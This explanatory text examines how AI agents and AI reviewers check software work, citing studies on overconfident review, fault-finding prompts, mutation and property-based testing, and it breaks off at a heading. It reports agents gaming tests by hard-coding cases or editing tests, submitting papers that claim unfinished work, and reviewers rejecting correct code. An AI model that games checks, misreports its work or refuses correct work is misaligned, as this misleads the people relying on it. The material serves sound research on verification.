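Ivanov and colleagues suggest that this overconfidence is a form of specification gaming, satisfying a measurable goal instead of the intended one. They think that training on code, where passing tests and running without errors count as success, teaches agents to treat the two goals as the same. That is possible, but their experiment did not examine training. The agent that searched for "American" could not see the test used to judge its work and had no evident reason to prefer the wrong search, so it may just have chosen a poor shortcut.

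"Gaming" is a more useful word for when an agent makes a check pass without doing what the check is for. Suppose the owner supplies a test file with three duplicates, and the agent writes code that drops only those three rows, or edits the test so that it always passes. A reviewer could find this by reading the code and any changes to the test. Trying a new duplicate would also reveal the trick, but not the original faulty import.

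It is harder to show that the agent gamed the test deliberately. An agent might copy the three order numbers into its code because it misunderstood what the file was for. Its written reasoning might show that it knew the code would fail on other files, though agents don't write down everything that affects their choices. Researchers could also run the same task once with the test visible and once with it hidden. If the agent copied the numbers only when it could see the test, a misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

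A report is false if it contradicts the record of what happened. If the agent claims to have tested a returning customer's order but its log shows no such test, the report is false even if the import works. Lee and colleagues checked for false reports by comparing 135 submitted papers with their code and logs, and found that 114 failed at least one integrity requirement. In 85, reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. Only two presented results written directly into the code as if the program had computed them.

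These counts come from an AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the nine agents judged and had the best integrity record among them. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 submissions as not honest, but a contradiction between a paper and a log does not show what caused it. An agent may change its code after writing the paper and forget to update the text. If the agent that counted 41 of 41 experiments wrote that all planned experiments were complete, the statement would be false, but it would match the result of the agent's own check. It would be much harder to excuse an agent that claimed to have run every experiment after its log recorded four as missing.

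### Does a missed error show confirmation bias?

A missed error does not by itself show confirmation bias. The agent may not have known the right answer, may have had no way to test the case, or may have run a good test that happened to miss the error. In the study by Luo and colleagues, the agents' checks flagged most of the wrong solutions and nearly 10 per cent of the right ones, so the agents were not looking only for success.

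Agents also do badly when checking work they have no reason to think is theirs. Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 pieces of code, half of them wrong, without saying who had written them. The models were right 53 per cent of the time. Seven of them accepted between 77 and 95 per cent of the wrong code, while the other three rejected between 41 and 58 per cent of the correct code. The lenient models may have expected the code to work, but the stricter ones were not much better at telling right code from wrong. Lack of skill therefore probably explains many of the errors that agents miss in their own work.

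Researchers could test agents for bias by adapting the experiment proposed for human reviewers. They would give agents the same faulty import, presented either as the agent's own repair or as a colleague's.

The experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues comes close to this, because the fault stayed the same and the models wrote worse tests when the code was in their conversation. They also showed each model the same faulty code in a new conversation, with no record that the model had written it. For all five models, the loss in fault detection was within three percentage points of the loss in the original conversation. Reading the code apparently misled the models, and having written it made little further difference.

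## What changes when a checker is told to look for faults

The shop owner can request a fault-finding review by asking a reviewer what is wrong with the import instead of whether it works. She hopes this will make the reviewer better at telling bad work from good, but it may just make the reviewer more doubtful about everything, including imports that are right. If most of the work is wrong, either change will make the reviewer's verdicts more accurate on average, so researchers have to look at verdicts on good and bad work separately to tell which change happened.

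### Considering the opposite

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, argued that several biases arise because people don't think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. They ran two experiments with 150 participants in total, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and the other on how people test an impression of someone's personality. They led some participants to consider the opposite, either by telling them to or by giving them materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. They asked others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request for fairness did.

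Nickerson describes a person with confirmation bias as someone who thinks he is already being fair, so asking him to be fair does little. Asking him to consider the opposite gives him a specific task. For example, telling a reviewer to be objective about an import doesn't change how she checks it, but asking her to suppose that it dropped an order it should have kept, and to say which one, may lead her to try a returning customer's order.

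Later studies applied the idea to anchoring, with mixed results. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found in 2000 that experts relied less on a suggested value after listing arguments against it. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) reported small effects. Participants saw a high starting figure and then rated a supplier. Considering the opposite lowered their stated chance of using the supplier again from 73.5 to 68.2 per cent, but made no clear difference to their rating of its service. The drop was significant only by a one-sided test, which is easier to pass than a two-sided one.

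*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* gives two explanations of why the technique works. People may average their first belief and its opposite, or they may feel less certain and so choose a more moderate answer. Neither explanation requires them to understand the evidence any better. Someone who goes from 90 to 70 per cent sure that an import works has become more accurate if the import is faulty, but less accurate if it works. The gains that language models made with Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal in Wason's number game went beyond such a drop in confidence, because a model could not have found the hidden rule through doubt alone.

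### Imagining that the work has failed

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has already failed and explain why. In *The premortem*, Collins describes a 2010 experiment by Veinott and colleagues in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Imagining failure lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

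A premortem may work better than a list of cons because someone who thinks a plan looks good can list only a few cons, but someone who assumes the plan failed has to explain why. However, the students were judging a plan on paper, so the experiment didn't show whether their loss of confidence was justified.

Collins also quotes a claim that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 per cent better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Researchers could score a reason as correct only if they knew why the outcome occurred, which is often unclear even afterwards. The figure may therefore reflect how many reasons people gave more than how many were right.

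Extra reasons can still help someone checking finished work, because she can turn them into tests. If the owner imagines a customer complaining next month that an order never arrived, she may ask what kind of order the import could lose, and then run one through it. The result is better evidence about the import than the change in her confidence.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

A group can also appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the group's view regardless of their own opinion. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes one of their experiments, in which each participant discussed a compensation case with three other people, whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Two of the three shared the participant's preference for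 a low payment. The third either agreed or argued for a high one. Some participants believed this dissenter was sincere, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The dissenter made the same arguments in both cases.

When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, the devil's advocate seemed mainly to have prompted thoughts that supported their original view. In a follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) varied whether participants knew the devil's advocate's real opinion, and measured the number and quality of participants' solutions. Sincere dissenters had a better effect than devil's advocates. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking, and that they can't properly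 argue with someone who is only pretending.

Assigned dissent can still be useful. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used dialectic inquiry, another formal way of introducing disagreement, but took longer to produce a plan.

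An AI reviewer told to find bugs is a kind of devil's advocate. However, Nemeth's experiments measured how dissent affects the people who hear it, not how arguing a position affects the critic's own judgement. Her participants also had only arguments to go on, but if a critic names a row that the import wrongly drops, the programmer can run that row and will get the same result whether or not the critic was sincere.

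### Asking AI reviewers to find bugs

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested a fault-finding instruction on AI reviewers. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across four files. Agents running on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks, and the benchmark's tests determined which of their patches (proposed changes to the code) were right. New agents running on the same models estimated the chance of success at several points:

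- Before the work began, an agent read the task and the existing code.
- When the work was a quarter, half and three quarters done, an agent read the record so far.
- After the work, an ordinary reviewer read the patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.
- A fault-finding reviewer read the same patch with the instruction "Your job is to find problems", then gave an estimate.

The reviewers could search and read the code but could not run it. The table shows their average estimates and how well they ranked the patches. The ranking score is the chance that a reviewer gives a randomly chosen correct patch a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 50 per cent.

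| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that were right | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate, ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate, fault-finding review | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Ranking score, ordinary review | 58% | 51% | 55% |
| Ranking score, fault-finding review | 55% | 57% | 64% |

Ordinary reviewers greatly overestimated the chance that a patch was correct and could barely tell correct patches from incorrect ones. They gave 72 per cent of the failing patches at least a 70 per cent chance of being correct. Reviewers told to look for faults did so for 45 per cent of the failing patches, but were still too optimistic on average.

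One patch that failed was meant to make a search on the book catalogue OpenLibrary return an extra identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a plausible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85 per cent chance of being right. The fault-finding reviewer noticed that a later step in the code would leave the identifier out, and gave the patch a 25 per cent chance. The instruction to look for faults helped much less on another failing patch, where the ordinary reviewer estimated 92 per cent and the fault-finding reviewer 85.

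A fault-finding review cost $0.52 on average, and an ordinary one cost $0.23. About 72 of every 100 patches were wrong, and the instruction stopped reviewers from confidently approving about 19 of those. The extra cost was about $1.50 for each mistaken approval prevented, not counting any harm from the lower estimates that correct patches also received.

Kaddour and colleagues explain that ordinary reviewers look for evidence that a patch is right and rarely try to show that it is wrong, and that telling them to look for faults counteracts this. But the fault-finding reviewers also took 23.4 steps on average, compared with 12.7 for ordinary reviewers. Ordinary reviewers might also have improved if they had spent as long on the code, but the study did not test this.

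Reviewers may also do worse because they have seen the patch. For all three models, agents that estimated the chance of success before the work began ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviewers did, although they had less information. In one case, an agent gave a change to a web browser a 45 per cent chance of success because the exact name of a setting would be hard to find. An ordinary reviewer then read a plausible patch and estimated 82 per cent, but the patch failed. The differences in ranking were small enough to be due to chance, but they are consistent with reviewers anchoring on a plausible patch.

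### Better judgement or general pessimism?

Suppose a reviewer is given ten imports, three of which are correct, and estimates the chance that each one is correct. The table shows the reviewer's first estimates and two ways a fault-finding instruction might change them.

| | Three right imports | Seven wrong imports | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 90, 80, 70 | 90, 90, 80, 80, 80, 70, 70 | 80% |
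| General pessimism | 40, 30, 20 | 40, 40, 30, 30, 30, 20, 20 | 30% |
| Better judgement | 70, 60, 50 | 30, 30, 20, 20, 20, 10, 10 | 32% |

In the second row, the reviewer has subtracted 50 points from every estimate. The average estimate now matches the share of imports that are right, so the reviewer is much better calibrated, but the order of the estimates hasn't changed. If the owner has time to examine only the three lowest-rated imports, she will still find two wrong and one right, and choosing three at random would do about as well. In the third row, the estimates have fallen by about as much on average, but the three lowest-rated imports are all wrong.

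The share of bad work that a reviewer confidently approves doesn't show whether the reviewer's judgement has improved or the reviewer has become more pessimistic in general. In the example, the ordinary reviewer gives all seven wrong imports at least 70 per cent, and with either change none of them scores that high. The fall from 72 to 45 per cent in the real study could therefore have come from either or both.

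To find out which it was, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the instruction lowered estimates for right and wrong patches.

| | Drop for right patches | Drop for wrong patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

Telling GPT-5.2-Codex to look for faults made it score patches lower in general. Raising the acceptance threshold for its ordinary reviews from 70 to 82 per cent would have almost the same effect, without paying for longer reviews.

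If she had records of past patches, she could improve the calibration further with Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts a reviewer's estimates using known outcomes. This cut the model's average calibration error from 42 percentage points to one, whereas the fault-finding instruction cut it only to 30. But the adjusted estimates would still rank the patches in the same order. A reviewer that gave every patch an estimate of 35 per cent would be well calibrated on average, but its estimates would not help her choose which patches to examine.

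For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further for wrong patches than for right ones. This suggests better judgement, but the evidence is weak. If the instruction affected right and wrong patches equally, differences this large would occur about 18 per cent of the time for Gemini and 9 per cent for Claude. Gemini's comparison included only 22 right patches.

The estimates made during the work show general pessimism more clearly. Claude's average estimate fell from 58 per cent a quarter of the way through to 17 per cent at three quarters, and it fell slightly further in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. At the three-quarter mark, GPT-5.2-Codex was better calibrated than in its fault-finding reviews, but it ranked runs only a little better than chance.

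### Rejecting correct code

Reviewers can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a correct and a faulty program for each of more than 700 programming tasks and asked whether each program met its description, without letting the models run the programs. One prompt asked only for yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

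The table gives results for HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Correct programs rejected: yes or no only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Faulty programs approved: yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 59% | 73% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26% | 23% | 34% | 9% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 34% | 36% | 2% | 1% |
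| Llama 3.1 8B | 57% | 87% | 84% | 17% | 6% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36% | 31% | 49% | 7% | 5% |

Every model rejected more correct programs when it had to provide fixes than when it only had to answer yes or no. On another set, MBPP, GPT-4o rejected 184 correct programs with the simplest prompt and 451 with the longest, while the number of faulty programs it approved fell from 19 to almost none. GPT-4o therefore rejected at least 14 more correct programs for each additional faulty program it caught.

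If half of all programs were faulty, one that GPT-4o rejected with the simplest prompt would have about a 73 per cent chance of being faulty. With the longest prompt, the chance would be about 53 per cent, so a rejection would be almost no evidence of a fault. An approval with that prompt would be very strong evidence that a program was correct, but GPT-4o would approve only about one correct program in eight.

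The longer prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have led the models to reject a program. The request for an explanation or a fix must itself have changed the verdict, perhaps because it suggested that there was a fault to find. A prompt that asks for analysis first might have a different effect. Jin and Chen cite earlier work in which models judged code better when they analysed it step by step before answering.

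They also classified the reasons models gave for 4,190 rejections of correct programs. In nearly half, the model claimed an error in the program's logic, often without an example that would demonstrate it. In another 14 per cent, it relied on requirements that the description did not contain, as if a reviewer rejected the shop's import for not correcting misspelt customer names. In 13 per cent, it claimed mistakes at boundaries, such as stopping one item too early, and in 12 per cent it misread the description.

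Models sometimes rejected faulty programs for the wrong reason. When models given the longest prompt correctly rejected a program, their explanations matched the actual type of fault between 38 and 75 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the set of tasks. An owner who receives a correct rejection may therefore still ask an agent to repair the wrong thing.

To reduce false alarms, Jin and Chen ran both the original program and the reviewer's proposed fix. They overturned the rejection if the two behaved the same way, or if the original passed the tests and the fix failed. They kept the rejection if the original failed and the fix passed. This reduced the average share of correct programs that the models rejected from 69 to 29 per cent on MBPP, while increasing false passes only slightly. But the method relied partly on the benchmark's own tests, which an owner checking new work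 would not have. If she did have them, she could run the original program against them and settle many of the cases without a reviewer.

Some of the rejections may have been defensible, because a task description can allow more than one reading and the benchmark counts only one as correct. The models are also well behind today's best, so the exact rates may no longer apply.

These reviewers were too strict, while those in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were too lenient. The programs here were short functions, in which a model can easily imagine a fault, whereas a real fault in a patch to several files may be hard to see. Asking for a yes or no may also have led to different behaviour than asking for a probability. An owner should therefore test her reviewer on a few imports she knows to be right and a few she knows to be wrong, to see which way it tends to err, before adding an instruction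 that is likely to make it stricter.

### Praise and authority in the prompt

Reviewers often get a description of the work with their instructions, and that description can affect their verdict too. In *Bias in the Loop: Auditing LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) showed AI judges two pieces of code, one good and one bad, and asked which was better. They added notes about the code's authors or style without changing the code itself. Each note favoured the first piece, which was the good one in half of the trials.

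The next table shows how often a small judge, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, chose the first piece when comparing programs written for a task.

| Note about the first piece | Chosen when it was good | Chosen when it was bad |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 56% |
| It follows an expert handbook | 78% | 76% |
| It is a refined revision | 87% | 83% |
| Its author has a confident, constructive tone | 93% | 92% |

With the note about tone, the judge chose the first piece more than nine times in ten, whether that piece was good or bad. The note would have seemed to raise the judge's accuracy from 61 to 93 per cent if it had been tested only on good code. But this judge could hardly tell good code from bad without a note, so the note could not have made it much worse at telling them apart.

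The notes swayed stronger judges less, but still had an effect. When the right program came second, Qwen3-4B chose it 75 per cent of the time without a note and 65 per cent of the time when a note described the wrong program as refined.

A note praising the right answer sometimes made a GPT model less likely to choose it. When the note said that the right answer followed an expert handbook, the model's accuracy rose from 80 to 84 per cent in judging programs but fell from 77 to 69 per cent in judging tests. A note that credited the right answer with "rich formatting and engaging trivia" lowered accuracy on tests to about 61 per cent.

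Zhao and colleagues recommend swapping the order of the two candidates and making controlled changes to the prompt, to see whether the verdict depends on the code or its presentation. The shop owner has only one import, but she can run a similar test by sending it to the reviewer twice, once with the agent's report and once with only her own definition of a duplicate. If the verdict changes, the report has influenced the reviewer, though possibly through useful information as well as tone.

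### A separate reviewer or a different model?

The reviewers in the study by Kaddour and colleagues were separate from the agents that wrote the patches. They started with the task, the patch and the code, but no record of the earlier work, and still overestimated the chance of success by 34 to 55 percentage points. Starting a new session is therefore not enough to produce a reliable review, although the study did not measure how much worse the original agents would have been at reviewing their own patches. The reviewers also could not run code, but in the study by Luo and colleagues, agents that could run checks on their own work still missed errors in 39 per cent of wrong solutions.

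Checking with a different model might help if it misses different errors. In a small comparison on 25 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini review patches from both models.

| Reviewer | Average estimate for GPT's patches | Average estimate for Gemini's patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91% | 72% |

They describe GPT as favouring its own patches and Gemini as doing the opposite. But both reviewers rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's, and GPT's patches did succeed more often across the full 100 tasks (35 per cent against 22 per cent). The reviewers may therefore have been responding partly to a real difference in quality. Both were far too optimistic about both sets of patches.

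GPT gave Gemini's patches lower, and so more realistic, estimates than Gemini did, but it was no better at picking out the right ones. Its ranking score for them was 39 per cent, which is worse than guessing, although 25 tasks are too few to show that it would do as badly on others. The estimates again fell without any sign of better judgement, though an owner who switched from a Gemini reviewer to a GPT one might see the lower estimates as a stricter review.

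The three models also often made the same mistake. Before starting work, they all gave the same prediction of success or failure on 87 per cent of tasks, and only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were correct. In fault-finding reviews, they agreed on 44 per cent of tasks, and 38 per cent of the shared predictions were correct. Kaddour and colleagues attribute this useful disagreement to the instruction. But the models had also seen finished patches before making the second set of predictions, so the instruction was not the only change. And because most patches failed, greater pessimism alone would have made more of the shared predictions correct.

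This evidence is too thin to show whether a different model adds more than a new instruction. To compare them, researchers would need to have the same model and a different one review the same patches, each with and without the fault-finding instruction, and measure how well they separate right patches from wrong ones. Until then, an owner shouldn't treat three models' approvals of an import as independent opinions.

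## Building checks that wrong work would fail

The owner can't easily tell how far to trust a reviewer's opinion, but she can try out a test before relying on it. If the test passes on an import that she knows has a particular fault, she can't use it to check the agent's import for that fault.

### Seeing the test fail

A programmer who fixes a bug can write a test for it and run the test on the old code before trusting a pass on the fixed code. If the test fails on the old code for the expected reason, it can detect the bug.

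In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026), Xu and Wu tested whether the checks that agents' repairs pass would fail on faulty code. They recorded the checks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran after its first edit in 643 attempts at 110 software repairs, then ran them on the original faulty code. Of the 2,548 passing checks they could compare this way, 46.0 per cent also passed on the faulty code. In one illustration, an agent repairing a routine that formats dates wrongly for some countries tests only that the output is text, which was already true before the repair. In 23.8 per cent of attempts without extra feedback, the agent submitted a repair supported only by checks that the faulty code also passed.

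Xu and Wu also told some agents when a passing test would have passed on the old code too. These agents submitted repairs on such weak evidence 7.8 percentage points less often than agents given only a general reminder about evidence. Running the tests on the old code took a median of 11 seconds per attempt. The reduction was smaller than the ten points Xu and Wu had set in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, and the number of correct repairs did not detectably change. With another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, the reminder helped, but adding the results from the old code made no further detectable difference.

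A test can fail on the old program for the wrong reason. If the owner's test file has a mistyped name, for example, the test will fail on every import. *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a test that exposes the reported defect from one that doesn't compile or that fails because of its environment. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026), which describes a tool for reproducing faults in agent software, therefore requires the test to fail in the way the user reported, pass on the repaired version, and run the real code instead of a stand-in.

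The old version also can't show whether a test would detect new damage. The shop's original import kept every row, while the agent's drops too many.

| Test | Original import | Agent's import | Correct import |
|---|---|---|---|
| The import drops a duplicate | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| The import keeps a returning customer's new order | Passes | Fails | Passes |

The test with a duplicate meets the fail-first standard but misses the agent's mistake. The test with a new order exposes the mistake, although Xu and Wu's method would count it as uninformative about the original fault. Some of their 46 per cent may therefore have been useful checks for damage. If the agent's import had been correct, the test with a new order would have passed on both versions, and the owner would not have known whether it could fail. She could find out by breaking a copy of the import, for example by making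 it drop every row.

A wrong repair can pass a good fail-first test. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) describes repairs that hide the symptom, fix only one of several faulty stages, or hard-code the answer for the test's input. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that agents that produce a repair and a test together sometimes write the test after the repair, see it pass, and stop examining their work, even though the developers' own repair would fail that test.

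### Mutation testing

Mutation testing breaks the program systematically. A tool makes many copies, each with one small fault, such as a reversed comparison or a minus sign in place of a plus. It then runs the tests on every copy. Testers call each copy a mutant, and say that the tests have killed it if at least one of them fails. The mutation score is

mutation score = mutants killed / mutants tested

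Suppose a programmer has an import that correctly removes duplicate rows, and three tests for it. Each test loads a file with two identical rows and checks that one remains. All three pass, and because the program is so simple, they also run every line of the code. She then plants five faults in the import and compares these tests with a single test on a four-row file. The file contains customer A's order 1, customer A's order 2, customer B's order 1, and customer A's order 1 again. The import should drop only the last row.

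| Planted fault | Three tests with duplicate pairs | One test with four rows |
|---|---|---|
| Drops nothing | Killed | Killed |
| Compares only customers | Survives | Killed |
| Compares only order numbers | Survives | Killed |
| Drops a row if either one matches | Survives | Killed |
| Compares each row only with the row before it | Survives | Killed |
| Mutation score | 1/5, or 20% | 5/5, or 100% |

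The three tests repeat one another, so adding a hundred more like them would leave the score at 20 per cent. The score estimates the tests' severity, but only for faults like the planted ones.

Some changes to the code don't affect what it does. Testers call these equivalent mutants, and no test can kill them. For example, if the import searches earlier rows from last to first instead of first to last, it still drops the same rows. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) leaves equivalent mutants out of the score. If the programmer counted this one, the four-row test would score five out of six.

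A perfect mutation score doesn't show that the program is right. The import might have no code for removing stray spaces from order numbers, and a tool that only alters existing code can't plant a fault there. Tests that contain the same mistake as the import can also catch most of the faults the tool plants in it.

*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) describes planted faults as "falsification tests" of the belief that a set of tests catches failures, and as especially important when one agent writes both the code and the tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (2026), Pasternak, Langley and colleagues removed the tests from 240 software projects, had three coding agents write new ones, and used planted faults to compare them with the original human-written tests. All three agents' tests had higher average mutation scores (the share of planted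 faults caught) than the originals. The agents' lead shrank on larger projects, where Codex, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, was about level with people.

Much of the agents' advantage came from writing more tests. Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 5, typically wrote about seven times as many as people. Each of its tests covered 2.2 lines of the program on average, while human-written tests averaged 8.5. Pasternak and colleagues also replaced the body of every function with code that did nothing and counted the tests that still passed. Claude Code had the highest average share of these empty tests.

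These projects already had working code, so the scores don't show how well agents would find mistakes in code they had just written. In 11.1 per cent of 675 further runs, Codex kept a test with a poor oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the program behaved correctly. In some of these runs, it had identified the program's behaviour as wrong and still wrote a test that required that behaviour.

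Language models can also choose which faults to plant. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts from a past privacy fault, plants similar faults in other code, and writes tests to catch those that existing tests miss. Of the 571 tests it produced, 277 ran no new lines of code, so a team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them. Engineers accepted 73 per cent of the tests they reviewed, although they considered only 36 per cent relevant to privacy.

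In a sample of 381 mutants, Foster and colleagues found that the planted fault was harmless in 36 per cent, which behaved exactly like the original. Sometimes the model had only added a comment that it was introducing a bug. These comments easily misled a second model used to filter out harmless mutants. After the researchers removed the comments and discarded identical copies, the share of harmless mutants that the filter caught rose from 47 to 96 per cent.

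Mutation scores can be high on simple programs. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a method in which a model is given the mutants that survived and prompted to write tests that kill them. The method scored about 89 per cent on two sets of short programs. But *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests* (2026) cites research in which the link between mutation scores and detecting real faults weakened sharply once the researchers controlled for the number of tests. Claude Code wrote so many tests that its high scores should be treated with caution.

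### Looking for unintended changes

Fail-first tests look for a fault that a repair should have removed. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, looked for faults that a change had introduced, using tests that pass on the old code and fail on the new. One version of their system works like this:

1. A language model infers what the change is for and lists ways it could go wrong.
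2. It plants each of these faults in the old code.
3. It writes tests that pass on the old code and fail on the planted faults.
4. The system runs these tests on the actual change.

Of these tests, 6.4 per cent failed on the actual change, compared with only 0.8 per cent of the tests that Meta's earlier mutation system wrote without seeing the change. A test can also fail because the change worked as intended. The shop's new import, for example, is supposed to behave differently when it meets a duplicate. Automatic filters and human reviewers therefore sorted the failures before engineers were asked about 41 of them. The engineers confirmed eight as faults, four of which would have caused serious failures.

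About 80 per cent of these alerts were false alarms, but Becker and colleagues report that engineers could dismiss one within minutes. The engineer read a description of how the behaviour had changed and was asked whether they had intended it. In the shop, the agent could tell the owner that the old import kept a customer's second order and the new one drops it. She could say, without reading any code, whether she wanted that change.

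### Cases the author did not think of

Someone still has to think of the inputs for all these tests. Boundary values are an easy place to start. They are the smallest and largest inputs, and the last ones before a program's behaviour changes. For the import, they include an empty file and a file with one row. If the program reads 500 rows at a time and doesn't keep the earlier ones, the tester can put the two copies of a duplicate in rows 500 and 501. These tests expose mistakes about where something starts or stops, but they miss mistakes in ordinary cases, and the tester may not know where the boundaries are.

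A file with no duplicates is a useful negative test, because every row should reach the database. This test exposes unwanted changes but not missed duplicates.

Property-based testing replaces hand-picked cases with a general rule. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) defines a property as a condition on a program's behaviour that must hold for every input of a stated kind. The tester writes the condition and a generator that produces many inputs. The testing software runs the program on each input and checks the condition. When a case fails, the software searches for simpler versions that still fail, a process called shrinking, and reports a small counterexample.

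For example, the owner could require that no two rows in the database have the same customer and order number, but the faulty import always satisfies this rule because it keeps only one row per customer. She also needs a rule that every combination of customer and order number in the file reaches the database. If the import broke this rule on a generated file of 40 rows, the software might shrink the file to two rows with the same customer and different order numbers. Naziri and colleagues give a similar example with a sorting program. A test that checks only whether the output is in order will pass a program that loses some of the numbers.

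A good rule can still miss a mistake if the generator rarely produces inputs that trigger it. If the generator picks each row's customer at random from a million names, only about one ten-row file in 22,000 will contain the same customer twice. Hypothesis, a testing library for Python, tries 100 inputs by default, so it would almost certainly miss the agent's mistake. If the generator picked from only five customers and a few order numbers, nearly every file would expose the mistake.

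Metamorphic testing compares two runs whose inputs differ in a known way, which is useful when nobody knows the right answer for either run. For example, shuffling the rows of an order file should not change which combinations of customer and order number reach the database. The faulty import keeps only each customer's first order, so shuffling the rows changes which orders it keeps. The owner can discover the fault without knowing how many duplicates the file contains.

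Some relations don't expose the fault. Importing the file with a second copy of itself attached should also leave the result unchanged, but the faulty import passes that test. Metamorphic testing also misses mistakes that affect both runs in the same way, such as storing every price at a hundred times its correct value.

### Bugs found and false alarms

Language models can now write property-based tests for large programs. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, had an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 Python packages. It produced 984 bug reports at an average cost of $5.56 each. The researchers reviewed 50 and judged 56 per cent to be valid and 32 per cent to be worth reporting to the packages' maintainers. At that rate, each valid report cost about $10, not counting reviewers' time. The share of valid reports may be lower overall, because the researchers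 sampled only from the 80 per cent that a model had scored highest.

The agent found that NumPy, a widely used mathematics library, sometimes returned negative numbers from a distribution that has no negative values, and the maintainers accepted a correction. The agent also raised a false alarm based on a rule that seemed obvious, that a function for calculating Easter should always return a Sunday. The function sometimes returned another day when using the Julian calendar, which the maintainers said was intended, though they agreed that it was confusing.

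Naziri and colleagues applied Maaz and colleagues' method to ten programs, including databases and compilers, using the newer Claude Opus 5. They examined 30 of the 627 distinct failures from one set of tests and found that only nine were real faults. In a larger search, an agent discarded failures that it judged false, and the researchers read and reproduced the rest before reporting them. Maintainers had confirmed 109 of the 180 reported bugs and rejected three, while 68 awaited a decision. Other people had already reported 44 of the confirmed bugs.

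The false-alarm rate therefore depends on where it is measured. It was 70 per cent in the sample of raw failures, but maintainers rejected fewer than 3 per cent of the reports they had decided on. Anyone who uses these tests without such filtering will have to do much of it themselves.

Only 24 of the 180 reported bugs were crashes or similarly obvious failures. The other 156 produced wrong results, which a test can detect only if it checks for the correct result. Naziri and colleagues also warn against looking only at the final version of a test. In one case, the agent found and reported a failure, but its final test no longer generated the inputs that caused the failure, so the test would have passed if anyone had rerun it.

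### An oracle from outside the work

An owner who knows which case to try still needs to know the right result. If she takes it from the import's own output, the test will pass even if the import is wrong. She can instead calculate it by a second method, use a case with a known answer, or check the original source.

A second method should start from the requirement, not from the first program. A simple example is counting the file's duplicates without using the agent's code. One test written for Naziri and colleagues compared a text-replacement function in the ArangoDB database with Python's. When the text was empty, Python returned an empty text, but ArangoDB returned no value and a warning. The developers confirmed the fault and fixed it the next day.

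If two methods disagree, at least one of them is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which. If they agree, both may still rest on the same misunderstanding. In another of the tests, an agent wrote a short program from the manual for cronie, a job scheduler, and compared its schedules with cronie's. The program shared no code with cronie, so the comparison could expose mistakes in cronie's code, but the expected schedule still depended on the agent's reading of the manual.

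Testing against known answers avoids some of this risk. The owner can write a ten-row file by hand and decide which rows the import should keep before running it. Or she can use an old file whose orders her bookkeeper has already checked. Small files are easy to get right but may lack the oddities of real ones, such as stray spaces. Checking the original source of the orders, such as the payment company's records, can reveal orders that never reached the file, which a comparison between the file and the database would miss.

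### Summaries, data and citations

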